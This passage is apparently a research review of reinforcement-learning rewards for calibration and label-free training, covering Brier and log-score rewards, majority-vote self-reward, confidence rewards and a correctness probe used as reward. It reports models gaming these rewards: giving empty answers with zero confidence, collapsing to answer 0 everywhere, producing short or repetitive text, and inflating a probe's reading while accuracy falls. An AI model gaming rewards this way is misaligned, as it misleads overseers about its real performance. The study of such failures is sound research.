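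With the logarithmic score, the difference is $1+\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is negative below a confidence of about 0.27 and falls without limit as $c$ approaches zero. Giving up scores higher than a truthful attempt whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. Raising the correctness reward to $\lambda$ points lowers the confidence at which the difference turns negative to $1/(1+e^\lambda)$, which can be very small but never zero. Tan and colleagues scale the logarithmic term by $1/\ln 202$, which puts this threshold at 1/203, and suggest restricting confidence to values above it.

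### Models that gave up

A model can learn to exploit these loopholes during training. Damani and colleagues first trained a model for correctness, then rewarded it only for its Brier score. It learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it zero accuracy but a perfect ECE and Brier score of 0.00.

They also tested the logarithmic score on a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then predicted the next draw. When trained on correctness plus the logarithmic score, it almost always gave an invalid option with zero confidence, and again had zero accuracy and zero ECE. When trained on correctness plus the Brier score, it got 34.4 per cent right, with an ECE of 0.02. The prompt had told the model that it could give the invalid option, so it didn't have to discover this during training.

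On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, accuracy was only slightly lower with the logarithmic reward (59.5 per cent) than with the Brier reward (62.1 per cent). Damani and colleagues suggest that the data and the size of the model determine whether the model gives up on answering correctly.

Tan and colleagues did see it give up on real questions, using a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B Instruct. They trained it on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed two source passages at random, and counted questions as harder if those passages were relevant. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

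| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness + scaled-down log score | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |

The two schemes with a large loophole lost proportionally more accuracy on harder questions, as the theory predicts. An easy test set would show much less of this loss, so it could be hard to notice in practice. On DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, both schemes drove accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty. On the easier BigMath set, the doubled Brier reward did almost no damage.

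Meeting the condition did not always protect accuracy. A model trained with a hybrid of the two scores, which met the condition, solved only 33.1 per cent of easy DeepMath problems, against 53.1 per cent when trained on correctness alone. The hybrid's expected reward is about $p^2/2$ when the chance of success, $p$, is small, so raising $p$ from zero to 10 per cent adds only 0.005. The reward does increase with $p$, but the increase may be too small to drive learning.

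### Calibration rewards in practice

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with key paragraphs missing, and separately on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. They compared it with a model trained only for correctness, which stated its confidence afterwards.

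Lee and Lee (2026) have since repeated the comparison with three models in *RL-ARC*, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with one model in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. In each cell below, the first figure is for training on correctness only and the second is for RLCR. Unfamiliar tasks are benchmarks outside the training subject.

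| Study and model | Training subject | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | ECE on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9 → 72.7 | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9 → 54.8 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
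| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6 → 66.0 | 0.66 → 0.76 | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5 → 52.1 | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.53 → 0.28 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 64.2 → 65.3 | 0.73 → 0.82 | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

AUROC rose in every row, so the models became better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, an ability that calibration is supposed to indicate. Learning only to report their average accuracy would not have raised AUROC. But much of the improvement in the Brier score did not require this ability. In the first row, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, and a constant confidence of 62.1 per cent, the model's average accuracy, would have lowered it to about 0.235.

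The comparison also slightly favors RLCR, because the model trained only for correctness wasn't trained to state its confidence. A fairer comparison is with a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. On HotpotQA this classifier came close to RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.07. On mathematics it ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78, and had the same ECE. RLCR was better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, and it doesn't require running two models.

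The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when they prompted it to skip the analysis.

### Unfamiliar questions

On unfamiliar tasks, calibration rewards roughly halved the ECE, but the remaining error of 0.20 to 0.31 is large. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA was right 12 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, mostly from overconfidence. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, it gave a wrong name with 25 per cent confidence, while the model trained only for correctness gave a different wrong name with 100 per cent.

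On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the RLCR model was mainly underconfident. It was right 91 per cent of the time, with an ECE of 0.30. Since under 9 per cent of its answers were wrong, overconfidence can explain less than 0.09 of that error, and the rest must be underconfidence. One plausible explanation for both results is that the model had partly learned how often it was right on its training questions and applied that level of confidence to other questions.

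The correctness-only model appears much better calibrated than the RLCR model on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09. Its confidence was 85 to 100 per cent on every question, and the benchmark happened to be easy enough for its accuracy to match. Damani and colleagues call this apparent calibration a spurious correlation. The model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, against 0.73 for RLCR. Even so, its Brier score was better, at 0.09 against 0.17, because the RLCR model's better ranking did not make up for its underconfidence.

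### The cost in accuracy

The proof that RLCR rewards accuracy applies to the best possible policy, not to each training update. Ma and colleagues show that accuracy and calibration can conflict during training. If a model is overconfident and its more confident outputs are more often right, an update that lowers its average confidence tends to make those more accurate outputs less likely. They propose DCPO, which applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the confidence. Because the calibration reward treats the answer as fixed, the model can't improve its score by giving a worse one.

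Studies disagree about how much accuracy is lost when models are trained for calibration. Ma and colleagues report that DCPO was 4.3 per cent more accurate than RLCR on five mathematics benchmarks, and the accuracy of Lee and Lee's Llama model fell by more than 7 points under RLCR. But Wang and colleagues found that RLCR was slightly more accurate than both correctness-only training and DCPO. The loss probably depends on the model and the training settings, and the evidence does not show that it is inevitable.

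Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, recovered much of the Llama model's loss, reaching an accuracy of 56.7 per cent and an ECE of 0.25. Under this method, the model also reports its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward falls with the squared gap between the two confidences, and when the answer is wrong, it falls with the square of the confidence in the reasoning. With this extra term, the model no longer maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the best report for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $p/(1+p(1-p))$, or 40 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent. That bias may lower the measured error of an overconfident model, but it would worsen the calibration of a model that was already calibrated.

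### Confidence that starts out high

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model produces. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before any calibration training and found that fewer than 5 per cent had a confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. They prove that the training update to each confidence value is proportional to its current probability, as it is for answers, so training rarely reinforces low values even where they would receive a higher reward.

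During training with three calibration methods, including RLCR and DCPO, ECE fell from about 24–26 per cent to 8–14 per cent, while AUROC also fell, from about 71–74 per cent to 64–68 per cent. The models' confidence moved closer to their average accuracy but became less able to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is a move towards the constant model. On the final mathematics tests, however, AUROC was higher than before training for each of the three methods, rising from 72 to 82 per cent for RLCR. This may be because the training runs discarded questions on which a model's sampled answers were all right or all wrong. If the training curves cover only the remaining questions, they leave out the cases where right and wrong answers are easiest to tell apart.

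Even the final RLCR model adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. For each question they sample 50 answers, and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They then train on equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model also learns to report low confidence. Adding this step to RLCR cut ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 per cent on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 per cent on unfamiliar tasks, and raised AUROC on both. CalibSFT alone lowered ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 46.9 to 25.5 per cent, but it also lowered AUROC from 65.7 to 61.2 per cent.

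All these methods need correct answers for the training questions. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model's own majority vote replaces those answers, agreement can rise quickly without a matching gain in accuracy.

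## Agreement between a model's own answers as a reward

Calibration rewards require knowing which answers are right, but anyone can measure agreement without that knowledge by asking a model the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes up. People treat a high count as evidence of correctness because a question usually has many wrong answers and only one right one. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40 per cent of the time and spreads its other attempts evenly over twelve wrong answers. In 64 attempts, the right answer turns up about 26 times and each wrong one about three times. The most frequent answer is then almost certainly right, even though most attempts are wrong.

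Rewarding agreement only works if the model's wrong answers vary. If the model gives the same wrong answer half the time, perhaps because of a common misconception, taking more samples only makes a wrong majority more likely.

Majority-vote reward turns agreement into a training target. The model samples a group of answers to each question, and a program treats the most frequent answer as the correct one. Answers that match it earn 1 and the others earn 0. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average effect in a simple case with two possible answers and three samples per question. If the model gives the first answer with probability $p$, training changes that answer's log-odds in proportion to

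$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so training favours whichever answer is already more likely, whether or not it is correct.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewarding a model for giving its own majority answer pushes the probability of that answer towards 1, as long as the majority answer stays the same. If each round of training fully optimised the reward, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40 per cent would reach 64 per cent after one round and 83 per cent after two. Real updates are smaller but lead to the same result.

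### Gains without labels

Early results were better than this account allows, since it implies that training could at best teach the model to give its majority answer every time. Zuo and colleagues introduced majority-vote training in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), named for training the model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. They measured majority accuracy, the share of questions on which the most frequent of 64 answers is right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. Even the average accuracy of the model's single answers ended above 66.4 per cent, so it had learned more than to repeat its original majority answers.

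Wilson and colleagues also collected results from papers that compared majority-vote training with training on true labels. The table shows some of these results and a comparison by Yang and colleagues. The last column is the share of the gain from true-label training that majority-vote training achieved.

| Model | Before training (%) | Majority vote (%) | True labels (%) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
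| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.9 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 56.2 | 59.1 | 60.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43 | 78.5 | 78 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 52 | 71 | 86.5 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Yang and colleagues) | 33.2 | 51.6 | 78.7 | 40% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because Yang and colleagues trained on the test questions, so the 78.7 per cent includes any gain from memorising the answers. The other rows show that voting can come close to true labels, though not reliably.

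### Zero as the answer to everything

The gains do not last if training continues. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with true labels. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained on votes at first matched or beat the one trained on true labels. Then its answers kept converging while its accuracy fell. Nearly every setting they tried for the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of samples eventually led to a decline. Combining the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps.

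Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed an extreme case in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward, and its scores improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model answered 0 both to a question about how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration and to one about the maximum speed of a wheel slowed by friction. It earned the full reward because all its samples agreed.

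In both cases the model reasoned correctly, finding that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and deriving the right formula for the wheel, but it gave 0 as its final answer. So on these two questions at least, the model could still solve the problem, and training had changed only what it reported.

Training with this reward is also unlikely to undo the collapse. When all the answers to a question agree, each earns the average reward. In most methods every advantage is then zero, so the question provides no training signal.

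Majority voting failed in some of these experiments but not all. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, improved and stayed stable, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse even as its reward rose.

### How wrong votes can push in the right direction

A vote on one question can't show that its majority answer is wrong, so any correction during training has to come from other questions. Wilson and colleagues tested for this by training Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes and checking it on difficult problems left out of training. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the trained model's majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, or 20 per cent. Resampling the same model corrected only 7 per cent of wrong majorities, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

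Their explanation starts from the fact that a model learns from many questions at once. In each step it answers a batch of questions, here 256, and training adds up the weight changes from each question, so a single question has little influence on the sum. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. The first training batch had 76 questions on which the majority answer was wrong but some sampled answers were right. For 82 per cent of them, the combined update still made right answers more likely.

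Whether the update as a whole goes in the right direction therefore depends on how the errors from different questions add up. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update that true labels would give and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the one that majority votes give on the same answers. The second can be split into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-b)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp.$$

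The number $b$ is the shrinkage. If it is 0.2, the model moves 80 per cent as far in the true-label direction, much as if the learning rate were lower. The other part, $E_\perp$, moves the model in a direction that true labels would not. The misdirection, $R$, is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{true}}$.

The size of $R$ depends on how vectors add. If $B$ vectors have typical length $s$ and average alignment $\rho$, which is roughly the average cosine of the angle between pairs, then the squared length of their sum is

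$$Bs^2\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho\bigr).$$

Vectors with unrelated directions have $\rho=0$ and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of $B$. Even a slight common direction eventually makes the sum grow in proportion to $B$.

Wilson and colleagues apply this formula to the errors and to the true-label updates. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions have wrong majority answers. Let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ be the typical length and alignment of the misdirecting errors on those questions, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ the same quantities for the true-label updates. Their Proposition 2 is

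$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

In a batch of 256 with 30 per cent wrong labels, equal lengths and a true-label alignment of 0.02, unrelated errors give an $R^2$ of 0.3/6.1, so the misdirection is about 0.22. If the errors are aligned at 0.045, the numerator of the second fraction rises from 1 to 4.41 and the misdirection is about 0.47. The table shows the effect of larger batches and more wrong labels.

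| Wrong labels | Alignment of errors | Batch of 256 | Batch of 2,560 | Limit for very large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.045 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Doubling the number of unrelated errors does less damage than slightly aligning the original errors. Larger batches eventually remove the misdirection from unrelated errors but barely reduce it when the errors are aligned.

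### Do the errors cancel in real models?

The proposition doesn't establish whether real voting errors are unrelated, so Wilson and colleagues measured them on five models before any training. They stored a compressed gradient for each sampled answer, which let them compute the update any reward would give on those same answers. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

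Even two true-label updates differ if they come from different questions, so Wilson and colleagues split the questions in half and used the agreement between the two halves' true-label updates as a ceiling. The last column corrects for this sampling noise and estimates the cosine for very large batches. These estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

| Model | Two true-label updates | Vote and true-label updates | Corrected cosine |
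|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

On average, majority votes push all five models in nearly the same direction as true labels would, although the intervals for the Llama models reach down to 0.92 and 0.94. In Qwen3-4B-Base, voting errors on questions with a wrong majority had an average alignment of 0.0002, no higher than random rewards produced. True-label updates had an alignment of 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong.

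These figures exclude questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because true labels then give no update to compare with. That left 164 of the 256 questions in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch. But when all the sampled answers are wrong, a vote still rewards a wrong answer. Including all 256 questions raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. The part of the vote update along the true-label direction also grew, so the angle between the vote and true-label updates widened only from about 22 to 28 degrees, and the corrected cosine was still 0.985.

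Wilson and colleagues then took true labels for answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and corrupted them in two ways. One was to flip labels at random. The other was to flip the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The corrected cosines with the true-label update were:

| Share of labels flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
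| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips shorten the average update without changing its direction, which also matters for dishonesty detectors whose errors are random. With 30 per cent of labels flipped at random, the expected update is 40 per cent of its original length. Flipping about the same number of labels according to answer length made the update almost perpendicular to the true-label update, and pointing slightly backwards, because the errors consistently favoured short answers. These errors had an alignment of 0.042 to 0.048, close to the 0.045 in the worked example.

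High error alignment is not always so harmful. A ready-made reward model had an error alignment of 0.054, yet its corrected cosine was 0.98. Under Proposition 2, this can happen if the errors are small, or if they mostly shrink the update instead of changing its direction.

### True labels still end ahead

Training on votes and training on true labels can produce different results even if both push a model in the same direction at every step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways on the same sequence of questions. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with votes and to 84.5 per cent with true labels. The accuracy of single answers rose by similar amounts, 24 points with votes and 26 with true labels. Training on votes had mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more consistently, with fewer improvements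 to the majority answer.

If misdirection within each step had caused the gap, larger batches should have closed it. Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch to 512 questions, but after 10 steps majority accuracy on the hardest problems was still 54.5 per cent, against 58.2 per cent with true labels. The uncertainty interval for that difference just includes zero, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

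They also checked whether the errors from different steps cancel. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors of two steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for true-label updates and 0.001 for random rewards. The errors therefore had a small recurring component, and their sum grew slightly faster than it would have if their directions had been random. The run lasted only 26 steps, too few to show the effect over hundreds of steps.

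### Questions that lock into an answer

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, study how majority-vote training affects a model's answers to individual questions over longer periods. They find that the model soon settles on one answer to each question and keeps it. In the experiments that ran for 300 steps, the answers to 1,792 questions settled, and no other answer later overtook any of them.

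The outcome depends on a short race at the start. Suppose two answers are almost equally likely. A few samples that happen to favour one of them make it the majority, the reward then makes it more likely, and it wins more of the later votes. In the simplest version of their model, where raising the score of one answer leaves the other scores alone, the probability that the initial runner-up wins is approximately

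$$P\!\left(Y>\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here $Y$ is a standard normal variable, $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two answers in log-odds, $\eta$ is the effective size of each training step, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. If the gap is half the noise $\bar\sigma\sqrt\eta$, the runner-up wins about 31 per cent of the time. Steps a quarter as large would halve the noise and lower that figure to about 16 per cent.

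In a real network, changing the score of one answer also changes the scores of the others, which can favour either of the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and included them in a simulation. They tested it with three models on ten-option multiple-choice questions. Its predictions of whether the leading answer would win had Brier scores 0.06 to 0.08 lower than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes, even though the simulation used no outcomes. The theory covers only single-token answers, such as the letter of an option, so it may not carry over to long reasoning.

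Lock-in helps explain how votes can match true labels at first and still do harm later. Wilson and colleagues' result concerns the sum over many different questions, whose errors cancel because each question has its own wrong answer. If training keeps returning to a question on which the model has locked into a wrong answer, the error is much the same each time and accumulates. Wilson and colleagues used at most 6,656 questions from a pool of 29,000, so few, if any, would have come up twice. The longest runs by He and colleagues went through their questions about four times.

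Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though. He and colleagues also trained on only 32 questions for 600 steps, so the model saw each question 600 times. Its answers to those questions quickly converged, but its general performance did not collapse. A model can evidently settle on wrong answers to particular questions without starting to give the same answer to every question.

Hwang and colleagues found that training on one question can affect the outcome of another. When a model trained on 64 questions together, the answer that was ahead at the start won on 68 per cent of them, compared with 83 per cent when it trained on each question separately. Questions that settled early kept pushing the others toward their own winning answers.

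### How one answer can spread to every question

Ding offers a theory of how this influence could grow into a general collapse. Imagine $N$ questions, each with two possible answers, where half of them lean one way and half the other. The log-odds for question $i$ are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that question alone, $v$ is a preference shared by all the questions, and $\lambda$ is the strength of its effect. In a language model, $v$ might be a general tendency to answer 0.

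At first the two halves push $v$ in opposite directions and cancel out, which fits the unrelated errors that Wilson and colleagues measured. Then random sampling moves $v$ slightly toward one answer. The model's confidence rises on the questions where that answer was already more likely and falls on the others. While the probabilities are between 21 and 79 per cent, greater confidence means a stronger push, so the two halves no longer cancel and the shared preference grows.

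Each question is meanwhile becoming more certain of its own answer, which eventually stops this growth. The number of questions decides which process wins. With more questions, each one receives a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle. The shared preference receives a push from every question, so it grows at the same speed however many there are. This gives a critical number of questions,

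$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln\bigl(F^*/F(a)\bigr)},$$

above which one answer takes over. Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random disturbance, $F(a)$ is the push at the questions' starting confidence, and $F^*$, about 0.096, is the strongest push possible. In Ding's simulations the numerator came out at about 2.6. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a starting confidence of 62 per cent, the formula gives about 510 questions, and the simulations put the threshold at 536. Above it, agreement rose to 99.9 per cent while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent, which is chance.

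The theory matches the effect of dataset size that He and colleagues found. They trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer questions, but with 512 or more the reward consistently rose while accuracy fell. Their explanation is that the model can fit a small set of questions with local changes that don't change its general behaviour. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

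Ding tested the theory more directly on a small Transformer that compared the sums of two groups of three digits. One version was designed to cancel any preference shared by all the questions, and it never collapsed. Adding a shared preference back made it collapse, in virtually every run once the added preference was strong enough. This is good evidence that a shared preference can cause collapse. Predicting when collapse will happen is harder. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, although its initial measurements implied that the shared preference would barely grow. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

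### Rewards for confidence

Other methods reward a model for being confident instead of sampling answers and counting votes. They measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, not from the confidence it states, as in the previous section. They don't need known correct answers. He et al. compared four of these methods with majority voting, again on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and tuned the settings of each separately.

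| Reward | What earns a high score | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most frequent answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |
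| Probability | High product of the chosen tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the arithmetic. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and about 0.00003 for a hundred, so the product strongly favors short answers. Averaging removes that advantage but favors repetition. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 100 tokens of repeated text that the model can predict almost perfectly halves the average to about 0.25 without changing the answer.

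He and colleagues also trained the model with trajectory-level entropy on 25 problems, one at a time. Training changed whether the model's most likely answer was right in only three cases. In the other 22, it only made the model more confident in the answer that was already most likely, right or wrong.

Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting Rahman and colleagues tried, including mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where majority voting stayed stable. Yet Wilson and colleagues list six earlier results in which the same kind of reward achieved 76 to 111 per cent of the gain from true labels. Training length may explain some of this difference, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed only after about 200 steps.

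The theory of shared errors gives a reason to expect self-certainty to cause more problems than voting. Voting gives a wrong label only when the majority is wrong, but a confidence reward favours confident-sounding answers to every question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected cosine between the self-certainty update and the true-label update was 0.54. It rose to 0.96 when Wilson and colleagues controlled for answer length, so most of the difference in direction came from length. For the two Llama models, the same control lowered the cosine, from 0.86 to 0.79 for the smaller model and from 0.88 to 0.76 for the larger.

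### Remedies

One remedy is to make the votes depend less on how a question is worded. In Co-rewarding, a method by Zhang and colleagues, the model answers both the original question and a paraphrase. According to the formula that He and colleagues give, an answer gets one point for matching the majority on the original and another for matching the majority on the paraphrase. This should help when a wrong answer depends on a misleading phrase. The method does little to prevent a model from answering 0 to everything, since both majorities would be 0 and the answer would get both points.

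A reward for variety targets that failure more directly. Ding added a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across questions, which stopped the small Transformer from giving one answer to everything. Its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers stayed balanced but came to follow another pattern that many questions shared and that was unrelated to the task.

Yang and colleagues instead gave less weight to questions on which the samples contained very few distinct answers, and more weight to confident answers in the vote. With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 53.8 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent with ordinary majority voting and 78.7 per cent with true labels.

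Wilson and colleagues suggest using fresh, varied questions and taking each vote from the current version of the model. When they used the original model's votes to label answers from step 20, the labels were almost as accurate as those from the current model's votes (33 per cent correct, compared with 35 per cent). But the update based on the original model's votes moved the model only 63 per cent as far in the true-label direction as true labels would have, compared with 98 per cent for current votes.

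Stopping early is simpler, but the reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising through the collapse. He et al. define a model's collapse step as the point where the accuracy of its vote-based rewards falls below 1 per cent. Across seven models, those with a later collapse step tended to gain more from ordinary training on true labels. They describe the collapse step as a label-free way to choose a model for training, but finding it by their definition requires comparing the vote-based rewards with true ones.

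Preparing the model before reinforcement learning also helped. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning with majority voting then improved its performance, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version had gained nothing. The same preparation did not have this effect when final solutions replaced the worked reasoning.

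Another approach is to reward something that is easier to check than to produce. He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and had the model check whether its own expressions were correct. Around step 200 it began to earn rewards for wrong expressions, but the accuracy of its checks then recovered and the model went on improving. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned version rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. For this puzzle, a short program could do the checking instead, by confirming that an expression uses the given numbers and reaches the target. Passing that check would prove the expression correct, so the model could not earn the reward through agreement among wrong answers.

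## Probes for correct answers and hallucinations as rewards

Countdown is a number puzzle like the one He and colleagues used. A program can check every equation, so researchers can see exactly when a probe's reading stops matching the truth. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project for a Stanford course, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used one probe to choose among a model's answers, steer the model, and train it.

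### A probe that predicts right answers

The model has to reach a target by combining the given numbers, using each once. Given 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, for example, it could answer 97 − 46 + 11. The checking program, or verifier, gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 for anything else. Yeung and Ramaswamy took a Qwen2.5-0.5B model that had learned the format from worked examples and trained it on the verifier's scores for 100 steps. Its accuracy on a small test of 50 problems rose from 28.6 to 53.5 per cent.

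The probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer, taken at the marker that ends the written reasoning. It estimates the chance that the answer that follows is right. On new problems its AUROC was 0.98, up from 0.90 before the training on verifier scores. With a model three times larger, the AUROC was 0.97. A probe trained on random points in the reasoning reached 0.56. By the end of the reasoning the model has often found an equation that works, which probably makes the prediction much easier.

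The probe was useful for selecting answers. On 406 new problems, the model's first attempt was right 54.9 per cent of the time. Choosing the attempt with the highest probe reading from 16 attempts raised this to 67.0 per cent without changing the model. When Yeung and Ramaswamy had the model answer only if the reading was above 0.86, it answered about half the problems and got 98 per cent of those right.

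The gain was only 12 points despite an AUROC of 0.98, partly because that AUROC compares attempts at different problems, so some of it comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. Among attempts at the same problem, the average AUROC was 0.93. Selection also can't help when all 16 attempts are wrong.

### The same probe as the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained two models for 100 steps with the probe's estimate as the only reward. One run started from the verifier-trained model and the other from the model trained only on worked examples.

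| | From the verifier-trained model | From the examples-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's average reading | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.47 → 0.99 |
| Verifier result in the training log | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.17 |
| First answers right on test problems | 55.0% → 23.6% | 29.0% → 7.3% |

The headline loss of 25 points comes from the training log row of this table, and the loss of 22 comes from the test row, where the first model lost 31 points. The log probably averages the verifier's scores, including the 0.1 for each readable wrong equation. If 7.3 per cent of equations are right and the rest are readable but wrong, the average score is 0.166, which matches the last value logged for the second run.

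In the first run, the probe's reading rose from 0.45 to 0.56 over the first 20 steps, while the verifier's result held steady at 0.58. By step 60, the probe's reading had risen to 0.95 and the verifier's result had fallen to 0.39. In the second run, the verifier's result fell from 0.30 to 0.19 in the first 20 steps. The probe was trained on the verifier-trained model's activations, so it was less reliable on the second run's model from the start.

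The probe only scored finished outputs and no gradient passed through it, so this was milder pressure than putting the probe into the loss. Yeung and Ramaswamy nevertheless attribute the failure to giving the model "gradient access" to the probe.

### Structured prose with wrong arithmetic

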